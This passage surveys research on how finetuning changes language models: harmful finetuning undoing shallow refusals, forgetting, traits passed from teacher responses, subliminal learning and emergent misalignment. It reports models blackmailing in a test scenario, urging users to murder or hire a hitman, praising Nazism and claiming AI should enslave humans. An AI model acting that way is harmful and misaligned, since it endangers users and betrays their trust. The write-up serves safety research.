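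They also compared the chat model's token probabilities with the base model's across harmful answers. The two differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that, as one would expect from the training data. People who write sample refusals refuse from the first word, and hardly anyone writes a response that starts to help with a crime and then stops. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply the missing examples, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning for the training to penalise.

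Finetuning can therefore undo the refusal by changing only a few tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on harmful examples, the loss and the gradients were largest on the first tokens, and six updates raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Harmless examples have a weaker effect, but their responses also begin with an answer instead of an apology.

To test the explanation, they finetuned on harmless data with a loss that kept the probabilities of the first five response tokens close to their original values and left later tokens mostly free. After ordinary finetuning on conversation summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 23.4% of the requests. With the constraint, it did so for 3.2%, and its summary score fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. On school maths, the constraint reduced accuracy more, from 41.7% to 37.4%, though ordinary finetuning on that data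 had barely weakened refusals. Gemma-1.1-7B hardly lost any refusals on either dataset, so the loss also depends on the model.

Qi and colleagues trained the chat model to refuse even after starting a harmful answer, using examples that begin with part of such an answer and then turn into a refusal. The resulting model lost less of its safety when later finetuned on harmless data, but finetuning on harmful data could still undo it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) says current models still have the weakness, but it relies on the 2024 work for this claim.

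### Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning compared

Reinforcement learning usually damages old skills less than supervised finetuning does. Zhang and colleagues chose jigsaw puzzles because their starting models could not solve any. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B either with reinforcement learning or with supervised finetuning on one of three datasets: bare answers, reasoning written by GPT-4o, or correct reasoning written by the model trained with reinforcement learning.

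| Training | Updates | Puzzles solved | Locating objects | Reading documents | College-level questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 51.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27,360 | 75% | 89.4% | 94.4% | 50.0% |
| Supervised, answers only | 400 | 80% | 32.9% | 67.1% | 22.4% |
| Supervised, GPT-4o's reasoning | 4,100 | 78% | 52.5% | 92.1% | 46.1% |
| Supervised, reasoning from the reinforcement-learning model | 3,000 | 81% | 81.4% | 93.5% | 48.8% |

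Reinforcement learning used a learning rate ten times lower than the supervised runs, which may explain part of its advantage. The learning rate can't explain the difference between the last two rows, because those runs shared a method and settings. The last run made fewer updates, but the answers-only run made the fewest and forgot the most, so the text of the responses matters a good deal. The starting model assigned a much lower probability to GPT-4o's reasoning than to the reinforcement-learning model's reasoning, which was closer to what the starting model would have written itself.

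The same pattern appeared when Zhang and colleagues finetuned a text model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on maths. Its score for following instructions fell from 80.6% to 64.4% when it was trained on GPT-4o's reasoning, but only to 80.0% when the reasoning came from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

Models also seem more likely to keep refusing harmful requests after reinforcement learning than after supervised finetuning. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers improved reasoning while maintaining or even improving safety. Supervised finetuning on reasoning traces had made models comply with many more harmful requests.

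### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's responses from those of the starting model. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt,

KL = Σ p₀(response) × log [p₀(response) / p(response)]

where p₀ is the probability under the starting model, p is the probability under the finetuned model, and the sum runs over all possible responses. The KL divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the finetuned model gives less probability to responses that the starting model favoured. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

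The calculation works the same way for a single token. In the bacterium example, one training step changed the probabilities of "The", "In", "A" and "Well" from 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to about 0.33, 0.24, 0.38 and 0.05. The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.14 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues average KL divergence over prompts from the new task, so a developer can measure it without knowing which old skills are at risk. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning left scores on old skills almost unchanged as the new skill improved, while supervised finetuning lowered them. A curve based on KL divergence alone accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting across both methods.

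In a small image network, where measurements could be more precise, the figure was 96%. The network learned to tell odd digits from even ones, and forgetting was measured on pictures of clothing. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well, accounting for at most 58%.

The researchers also used the digit task to test the cause. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different labelings were correct. They found the correct labeling closest to the starting model's own predictions and used it for supervised finetuning. The network then forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that supervised finetuning causes more forgetting because of its targets, not the method itself.

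The bacterium example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model. Suppose that responses starting with "The" or "A" are right and the other two are wrong. Reinforcement learning can keep the original proportions of the right responses, ending with probabilities near 0.77 for "The" and 0.23 for "A". Supervised finetuning on the response "A bacterium" pushes the probability of "A" towards 1. KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. With the finetuned model first, it is 0.43 nats for reinforcement learning and 1.90 nats for supervised finetuning.

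Reinforcement learning also makes wrong responses less likely, but this does not seem to be why it causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a version trained only on the model's correct responses caused about as little. Many reinforcement-learning programs also penalise distance from the starting model, but *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that removing this penalty made little difference to forgetting in most tests.

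### Doubts about the explanation

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why larger changes in a model's behavior on the new task disrupt old knowledge. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes much of the damage to the large updates caused by tokens where the model confidently predicts one continuation but the sample response has another. Masking these tokens nearly eliminated forgetting, but it could also prevent the model from learning what an example is meant to teach.

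Distance does not fully explain how much a model loses either. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models moved equally far by a different measure of distance, yet one kept 95% of its old performance and the other 83%.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, question whether a model has to learn from its own responses. They trained small models to match a larger model's probabilities for every token, using responses written by either the small model or the larger one. At a learning rate of 0.00001, average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, they fell by 11 to 14 points, and it made little difference which model had written the responses.

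A higher learning rate may move the model further from its starting point, so this result is compatible with the link between distance and forgetting. It does suggest that some earlier comparisons overstated the effect of the source of the responses. But matching all of a teacher's probabilities is gentler than ordinary supervised finetuning, which pushes the probability of one token towards 1. With ordinary finetuning, Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but usually left the model worse at the new task, even after more passes over the data.

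### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old training data into the new. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, finetuned models of up to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text. Making just 1% of the mixture pretraining text prevented most of the forgetting and hardly affected the loss on the new text. Their results fit the formula

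rise in pretraining loss ≈ A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

where D is the number of finetuning tokens, N the number of weights, p the share of old text, and the other letters are constants for each kind of text. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74. At p = 0.01 the model forgets as if it had 6.4 times as many weights, which cuts the main term to about a quarter.

They measured forgetting only as loss on general text, so the 1% rule may not hold for refusals. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset in 2023, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that were most harmful fell from 31.8% to between 20% and 22%, still about four times the level before finetuning. More examples did not clearly help. Developers who finetune someone else's model also seldom have its original training data.

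A penalty on KL divergence needs a copy of the starting model for comparison, but no old data. The constraint on the first five tokens works similarly. The penalty that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts also worked better than methods that restrict the weights. The model learned about the same number of new facts with each method, but it still answered 91% of the old factual questions correctly with the penalty, compared with 78% to 84% with the other methods. This fits the finding that weight changes predict forgetting poorly.

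Another approach is to make the sample responses more like the model's own. In *RAFT* (2026), the starting model is given each prompt and sample response and rewrites the response in its own words. A program compares the meanings of the two versions and keeps the original if they differ too much. However, responses generated only once by the starting model may not be enough to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that training on the starting model's correct responses still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did, but generating new responses before each pass reduced forgetting substantially.

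In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) have the model generate responses throughout training. The model answers a prompt, and a copy of it that is also given the sample response supplies the target probabilities for each token. On a tool-use task, this copy was 0.68 nats from the starting model, while an ordinarily finetuned model was 1.26 nats away.

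They reported better results on both new and old tasks, but Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the new skill often suffered. The table shows their results for tool use, with scores for old skills averaged over five general tests.

| Model | New skill: ordinary finetuning | New skill: self-distillation | Old skills: before | Old skills: ordinary finetuning | Old skills: self-distillation |
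|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 60.8% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 62.9% | 60.8% | 62.0% | 57.0% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 35.1% | 66.0% | 64.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 62.9% | 63.9% | 63.6% | 60.8% | 59.1% |

The Llama model kept all its old skills, but its tool-use score fell below the 52.6% it had before training. Target probabilities computed along a model's own attempts may be of little use if most of those attempts are wrong. Zhu and colleagues instead compute the targets along the given sample response, which also saves the time spent generating text. Averaged over four new tasks, their method beat ordinary finetuning by 0.6 to 1.8 points, but after training on tool use, it scored less than one point higher than ordinary finetuning on the old skills.

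Replay and a lower learning rate are the easiest remedies to try first. Whichever remedy a developer chooses, they need to test the finetuned model on harmful requests as well as old skills, because a model that refuses fewer harmful requests than before can still score well on average on general tests.

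## What a model takes over from the author of its sample responses

Finetuning data can also give a model traits that nobody meant to teach, and later training may not remove them. In 2026 the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind finetuned the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual supervised data and did no further training. On a range of safety tests, these models scored much like the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

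Some of the tests posed a dilemma in a single prompt, and a judge model recorded how often Gemini chose wrongly and how often it recognised the prompt as a test. Others measured how often Gemini refused harmless requests that look harmful, and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. In a coding task, Gemini had to speed up a program, as measured by a timing script it could not edit, and the judge checked for cheating. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts and searched the responses for unwanted behaviour, though many of the hits were probably false alarms.

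The team warned against extending the result to other model families and said it might not hold for future versions of Gemini. Readers who commented on the Google DeepMind post suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, or that the tests might miss the properties it changes. One reader asked how much of the behaviour came from pretraining, which this comparison can't show because both versions share a base model.

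### Which traits followed the teacher

In June 2026 the Google DeepMind team tried to trace three unwelcome traits of the finetuned Gemini 3 Flash. The first was negative emotion, which a judge scored from 0 to 10 after a user had repeatedly told the model it was wrong. The second was doubt about the date, which the team measured by asking the model to summarize documents dated 2026 and counting how often it questioned whether it really was 2026. The third was blackmail, which the team tested in a highly contrived scenario that gave the model an opportunity for it.

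For comparison, they used Olmo 3, an open model that shows none of these traits after its own finetuning. They drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's finetuning data and prepared four sets of responses to them: the ones Olmo had trained on, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and new ones from each of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They finetuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set, so any difference between the resulting students had to come from the responses.

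Whether the student showed blackmail and doubt about the date depended on the teacher, the model that wrote its sample responses. Both behaviors persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, but not when the student trained on Olmo's original responses. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the students' scores also moved toward their teachers' scores.

The finetuned Olmo's clean record on blackmail may only reflect a lack of ability, because the model almost never notices that it could blackmail anyone. But the Gemini student trained on Olmo's responses noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, and it was the least likely to use it when it did. So the responses seem to have made the student less inclined to blackmail, as well as slightly less likely to notice that it could.

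Negative emotion fell when the team replaced Gemini's prompts with Olmo's, while changing the teacher made little difference. Gemini's prompts may leave open how to react to repeated criticism, or they may draw out frustrated responses that other prompts don't. Pretraining also matters, since the Olmo base model showed much less negative emotion than the Gemini base model after training on the same data.

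### Switching responses and dropping prompts

The team then mixed responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro with Olmo's original ones. When they chose the prompts at random, doubt about the date rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the responses. The blackmail results were noisier, and a smaller share of Gemini responses seemed to be enough.

Next they chose prompts by content. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date, and for 540 at least one involved roleplay. They did four training runs for each group. The table shows the results for doubt about the date, using the 734 date prompts. The results for blackmail, using the 540 roleplay prompts, followed the same pattern.

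| Prompts in the group | All other prompts | Does the student show the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini responses | Olmo responses | Yes |
| Olmo responses | Gemini responses | No |
| Dropped | Gemini responses | Yes |
| Dropped | Olmo responses | No |

Switching the responses to 734 prompts, about 7% of the total, removed doubt about the date, while dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. Filtering, the obvious way to remove a behaviour from a dataset, would therefore have achieved almost nothing here, even if a developer had found every example.

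The difference arises partly because switched examples train the model toward the opposite behaviour, giving it several hundred demonstrations of a teacher handling dates without suspicion. Deleted examples have no effect on the weights, so the model's behaviour on dates depends on what it generalizes from the other examples. The practical advice is therefore to replace bad responses instead of only deleting them.

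The team thinks that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that a student learns the blackmail along with the roleplay. That may be right, but nearly every other group of prompts they tried also affected blackmail. One group consisted of just 89 prompts from a safety dataset that Gemini or Olmo had refused, under 1% of the mixture. Using Gemini's responses to those prompts was enough to raise blackmail in a student otherwise trained on Olmo's responses. Roleplay can hardly be the whole cause if refusals also raise blackmail. By contrast, only the date prompts had an unusual effect on students' doubt about the date.

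### Why filtering might fail

Before running the experiments, the team listed seven possible reasons why a trait survives filtering. The table compares them with the results for blackmail and doubt about the date.

| Possible reason | What the results suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples slip past the filter, and the student generalises from them | Still open |
| The teacher's text carries the trait without showing it (subliminal learning) | The team counts the results against it |
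| The data tell the model that it is Gemini, and it behaves as pretraining text describes Gemini | Unlikely in a simple form, since the three traits behaved differently |
| The remaining responses fit an assistant persona that has the trait | Still open, with mild support from the smooth effect of random mixing |
| The prompts leave the tested situation open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Contradicted, though possible for negative emotion |
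| Certain prompts produce the trait, whoever answers them | Contradicted |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, and no finetuning data would remove it | Contradicted |

Filtering has also failed for agents. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students trained on records of a teacher's work picked up the unsafe behaviour even after a filter had removed the unsafe records. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's records. The rest were easy to distinguish from the base model's by their style, with plans of about 9 to 14 words instead of 65. But control teachers wrote just as tersely, and their students stayed close to normal in longer interactions, so the style alone does not explain the transfer. Heavy filtering does not explain it either, because with models of 14 and 32 billion weights the filter kept most of the data and the behaviour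 still transferred.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher model by training on data the teacher wrote, even if the data are unrelated to that trait, such as lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The teacher is given a system prompt saying that it loves some animal. It then continues number sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550", and a filter discards every response that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on the remaining prompts and responses by ordinary supervised finetuning, without the system prompt. It then answers questions about its favourite animal.

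According to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, a GPT-4.1 student named owls as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time after training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher that favored owls. Students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers did so 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the preference. In another experiment, a student told a user who was fed up with her husband to murder him in his sleep.

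*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes another control, in which Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the responses of GPT-4.1 nano. This kept the full set of numbers but destroyed their order and their pairing with prompts, and transfer dropped sharply. So the signal did not lie in a few special numbers. Cloud and colleagues also failed to get transfer between models that had started from different random weights, which suggested that transfer requires a model closely related to the teacher.

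A student model may take over something from its teacher that isn't quite a preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to their teacher's trait. The shift was similar whether the teacher loved or hated the trait. Students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite animal, but they still gave it a higher probability than the base model did.

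### Why a shared starting model helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small training step towards some trait, and the student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs. The theorem guarantees that the student's step goes partly in the same direction as the teacher's, provided the teacher's step changed those outputs at all.

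Gradient similarity, which determines how training on one prompt affects another, explains why. In a simplified example, the similarity between a question about favourite animals and a number prompt is a single number, 0.2. Training the teacher to raise its score for "owl" by 1 then raises its score for some number, say 087, by 0.2. When the student learns to match this increase, its score for "owl" rises by 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If the similarity is −0.2, the teacher's score for 087 falls and the student learns to match the fall, but the student's score for "owl" still rises by 0.04 because the two minus signs cancel. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the general version, in which a matrix multiplied by its own transpose replaces the squared similarity.

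A student with different starting weights has its own similarities. If its similarity is −0.2 where the teacher's is 0.2, the same training lowers "owl" by 0.04. Over many different numbers, these effects would tend to cancel out.

The theorem covers only a single small step, and real finetuning takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) points out that once a teacher has moved far from the starting point it shares with the student, the student can match its outputs in ways that have little to do with the trait. In the paper's small networks, the amount the student learned rose and then fell as the teacher moved farther from the start.

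*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens over many training steps. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using ten of its 13 outputs. The student started with the same weights as the teacher and trained on random noise alone, learning to match the other three outputs, which stood for nothing. It then classified real digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

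The gradient for matching those outputs pointed partly towards better digit recognition on 78% of the steps, though the average cosine was only 0.0075 (a cosine of 1 would mean the same direction). When Kitkana and Arora removed only the component towards better digit recognition from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the teacher's three outputs as well as before. For this small network, that is strong evidence that the mechanism in the theorem also drives long training runs.

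Language models raise a further difficulty, because the usual owl-loving teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its system text. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that this text acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations. When they kept the system text but removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, nearly all the transfer disappeared. When they added the direction without any system text, the resulting numbers transferred the trait. Finetuning shifted the student's activations in much the same direction, and undoing this shift removed more than half of the effect.

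Blank and colleagues could also predict which animals would transfer. For four of the 16 animals they tried on Qwen2.5-7B (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), neither adding the direction nor finetuning on the numbers ever made the model name the animal. Tang and colleagues found a similar relation in their own models, but could no longer detect it after controlling for the strength of the teacher's preference.

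### When it happens

Researchers disagreed for a while about whether subliminal learning was just an artifact of low-rank adapters. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank, around 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and absent under full finetuning. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student was trained, under Qwen's default system prompt, on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves. It mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt, close to the 9% before training.

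In July 2026 Lawrence Feng replied in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* that the earlier comparisons had used one learning rate for every rank. With a suitable rate for each, low ranks acquired the trait from 10,000 examples. Higher ranks and full finetuning needed far more, up to a million, and repeating the same examples was a poor substitute for new ones. Testing a finetuned model by sampling its answers can miss a trait it is acquiring. In one run the probability of "cat" rose steadily from the start, but the sampled answers hardly mentioned cats for a thousand updates.

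Tang and colleagues then showed that a shared starting model isn't strictly necessary either. They trained small base models, mostly with 160 million weights, on numbers generated by teachers finetuned to prefer an animal. They repeated this with many training settings and counted the students whose preference for the animal was stronger than every control student's. In the table, "starting weights" are the random weights from before pretraining, so only the first row has a teacher and student with the same base model. All the rows are for Pythia models, and the last also includes OLMo.

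| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
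| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

These results are not due to chance. With different starting weights and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, and chance would rarely produce more than 586. But the effects are small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the student had trained for so long that it had become worse at modelling language.

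The signal may also be simpler than the shuffling control suggested. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

### Whether it explains the Gemini results

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights, yet the tendencies to blackmail and to doubt the date passed from one to the other. The DeepMind team took this as evidence against subliminal learning, which at the time seemed to require that both models have the same starting weights. They also noted that the students doubted the date less often than their teachers and blackmailed more often.

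Both arguments have since weakened. Transfer between unrelated models occurs, and ordinary prose may transmit more than numbers can. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing a liking for New York City, Catholicism or Stalin from one model family to another through normal-looking text. A mismatch between the teacher's trait and the student's is also weak evidence. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), where each teacher and student shared a base model, students often gained more of a related trait than of the one their teacher had.

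The switching runs are better evidence against the subliminal account, at least for doubt about the date. If a signal hidden throughout Gemini's writing caused the trait, the trait's strength should depend on how much of that writing the student is trained on. But Gemini's responses to the 734 date prompts were enough to produce the trait, even when all the other responses were Olmo's. The student most likely learned it from the explicit content of those responses.

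That doesn't explain why the trait survived when the team dropped those prompts. The student then trained on 9,266 Gemini responses in which the judge model found no mention of a date, but it still doubted that it was 2026. It could have generalised from a milder habit, such as questioning what users say, or adopted a persona that would plausibly have such doubts. A subliminal signal could also have contributed.

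A developer could narrow this down by having an unrelated model paraphrase the remaining responses before training. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), paraphrasing has destroyed the hidden signal in earlier experiments. If the doubt survived a paraphrase, it would probably come from the meaning of the responses, and a developer might find it by reading them.

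## Narrow examples that change behaviour broadly

The Gemini students picked up traits that their teachers already had, but finetuning can also give a model traits that appear nowhere in its examples. In February 2025, researchers working with Owain Evans reported that a model they had finetuned to write insecure code also praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AI should enslave humans. They named the effect emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives the fullest account of it.

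### The insecure-code experiment

The dataset contains 6,000 requests for help with programming. Each sample response is code that has a security flaw and no comment or explanation. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file. The code copies it, then changes the permissions so that anyone on the computer can read, alter or run the copy. The researchers removed every mention of security from the requests, so the user never asks for a flaw.

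OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before it was finetuned to do so. Afterwards it wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-out coding requests. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It suggested that a user who was tired of their husband hire a hitman, and that a bored user try expired medicines. Across the eight questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before finetuning. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

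These figures depend on a judge model, also GPT-4o, whose instructions are in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and separately for coherence. Betley and colleagues discarded answers with a coherence score below 50. The misalignment rate is the share of the remaining answers that scored below 30 for agreement with human values. The judge could also label an answer as unrelated code instead of scoring it, because the finetuned models sometimes answered ordinary questions with a Python program.

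In longer tests, the insecure-code models also differed markedly from the control models on Machiavelli, which measures how often a model violates ethical norms in social decisions, and on TruthfulQA, which measures how often it repeats common falsehoods. They were more likely to deceive as well.

### What the controls rule out

The first control paired the same 6,000 requests with secure code. Models finetuned on this data did not become broadly misaligned, so the cause must involve the flaws in the insecure code, rather than finetuning in general or the loss of a polite assistant's habits after training on so much bare code.

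The second control tested whether finetuning on insecure code only weakens a model's refusals, as even harmless finetuning data can. Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with models finetuned to comply with harmful requests. The compliant models helped with such requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests, yet gave hostile answers to innocent questions.

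This comparison matters because one of the journal's referees thought the whole finding unsurprising. In the published *Peer Review File*, the referee cites earlier work showing that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, so narrow training could switch off refusals everywhere. But a user who says they are bored hasn't asked for anything a model would refuse, so losing the ability to refuse doesn't explain why the answer recommends expired medicines.

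For the third control, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example for educational purposes. Models trained on this data did not become misaligned in the same way. The misalignment therefore depended on the model giving insecure code to someone who had asked for ordinary help. The referees also worried that words in the insecure code such as "exploit", "kill" and "payload" might have caused the misalignment. This control largely rules that out, since the requested code contained the same words.

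Betley and colleagues conclude that the misalignment comes from the intent the examples suggest. One referee called the result "striking" for that reason, but another thought the educational requests might act as a strong harmless cue that overrides what the model would otherwise learn from the code, without the model representing anyone's intentions. The control can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that changing the prompt changes what the model learns from the response.

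### Number sequences and format

The effect also occurs without code. Betley and colleagues built a second dataset by telling GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and having it continue sequences of numbers. They kept 14,927 of these sequences and left the instruction out of the dataset. Many sequences contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o models finetuned on them gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Models finetuned on numbers that GPT-4o generated without that instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, gave almost none.

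The procedure closely resembles the one for subliminal learning. The controls show that numbers in general are harmless, but not whether the students learned from the visible associations of 666 or from a less obvious signal in the teacher's choices. One referee also suspected that the dataset was very repetitive, because few numbers have such associations.

Betley and colleagues found that the phrasing of the test questions greatly affected how often finetuned models gave misaligned answers. They asked each of the eight questions in three ways: unchanged, with a request to answer in a few words separated by commas, and with both that request and an opening list of random numbers. The last version, which looks most like the training data, produced the most misaligned answers. GPT-4o without finetuning gave no misaligned answers in any version.

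The insecure-code models likewise gave more misaligned answers when the system text asked for JSON, a data format that programmers use, or when the question required an answer formatted as Python text. The Python format raised the rate in every insecure-code model, including some that had shown no misalignment on the plain questions. A developer who tested one of those models only in ordinary conversation would have missed the misalignment.

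Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured the role of resemblance on a larger scale. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way. Before finetuning, they recorded the model's activations on each prompt and measured how far these were from the average activations on the training prompts. They then finetuned the model and had a judge score how evil its answers were. Prompts farther from the training data drew less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would mean a perfectly reversed order). Without the finetuning, the correlation was only −0.07. The −0.73 is somewhat inflated because it uses the best layer of each model, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

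The format of the training data also affects how much misalignment it produces. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises, with the same wrong advice inside the code, and rewrote insecure code as advice about programming. Changing the format reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average, and advice data generally produced more misalignment than code data. Most of the usual test questions ask for advice or opinions, so advice datasets may appear to have a stronger effect partly because they resemble the test.

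### The time course, and a base model

Betley and colleagues checked whether the broad change came only at the end of training, in which case a developer could avoid it by stopping early. They finetuned copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, on either the secure or the insecure code. Every 10 updates, they measured how often each copy wrote insecure code on 100 new requests and how often it gave misaligned answers to the eight questions.

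They also tracked the probability of single revealing words, because sampled answers can miss an early change. For example, when a user complains about their husband and the answer begins "You could consider hiring a", the next word might be "therapist" or "hitman".

These probabilities changed quickly in both groups at first, and the groups separated after about 40 updates. The misaligned words kept getting more probable in the insecure-code models, while in the others their probability levelled off or fell. The two groups' coding began to differ before the 40th update, and the difference kept growing afterwards. So the insecure-code models began to change in other ways before they had fully learned to write insecure code. Further passes over the same data did not make the misaligned choices much more probable.

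The effect might also depend on post-training, which teaches an assistant which responses are acceptable. Finetuning on insecure code might somehow reverse that training. Betley and colleagues therefore finetuned the base version of the same Qwen model. It responded to every question with code, so they put each question inside the source code of a small web application and let the model fill in the answer. The base model finetuned on insecure code often gave misaligned answers, and the one finetuned on secure code did not.

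Post-training therefore isn't necessary for the effect. The base model gave more misaligned answers than the assistant version did in the same setting, but that comparison is shaky because a prompt made of code is very close to the training data, and some answers could count as either insecure code or misalignment. One contained a line of web code that would display the message "join my cult", which is both a security flaw and a strange thing to say. The researchers raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 and read the remaining misaligned answers to check that most contained more than bad code.

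### Bad advice

Models finetuned on code tend to answer in code, which makes it awkward training data for this purpose. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues used three datasets of harmful advice in plain English, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. The sample responses include advice to give vinegar to a child who has swallowed bleach, and a claim that a kayaker doesn't strictly need a helmet and life jacket in rapids. According to Betley and colleagues, finetuning on these datasets produced misalignment rates of up to 40%.

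The datasets also produced the effect in small models. Turner and colleagues found it in Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. The rate rose with model size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma. A single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to produce the effect. Studying it therefore took much less compute, and many later experiments use these three datasets.

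Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested a wider range of subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. It also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They then finetuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each resulting model 44 unrelated questions. They graded the replies with a stricter judge, which did not count a wish for more power alone as misaligned.

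Training on the wrong answers caused broad misalignment in all eight areas, while training on the correct answers caused none. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o responded to a user who needed cash quickly by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The rate of misalignment varied little by subject, which is surprising because bad medical advice can kill someone and a wrong maths answer usually can't. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, training on mistaken answers to school maths problems similarly led to evil, sycophantic and made-up responses.

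Finetuning on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than finetuning on obviously wrong advice. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because models finetuned on the obvious errors more often gave absurd or satirical answers, which the judge classed as incoherent. Still, the result gives developers no reason to think a dataset is safe because its mistakes are subtle, and reviewers are most likely to miss subtle mistakes.

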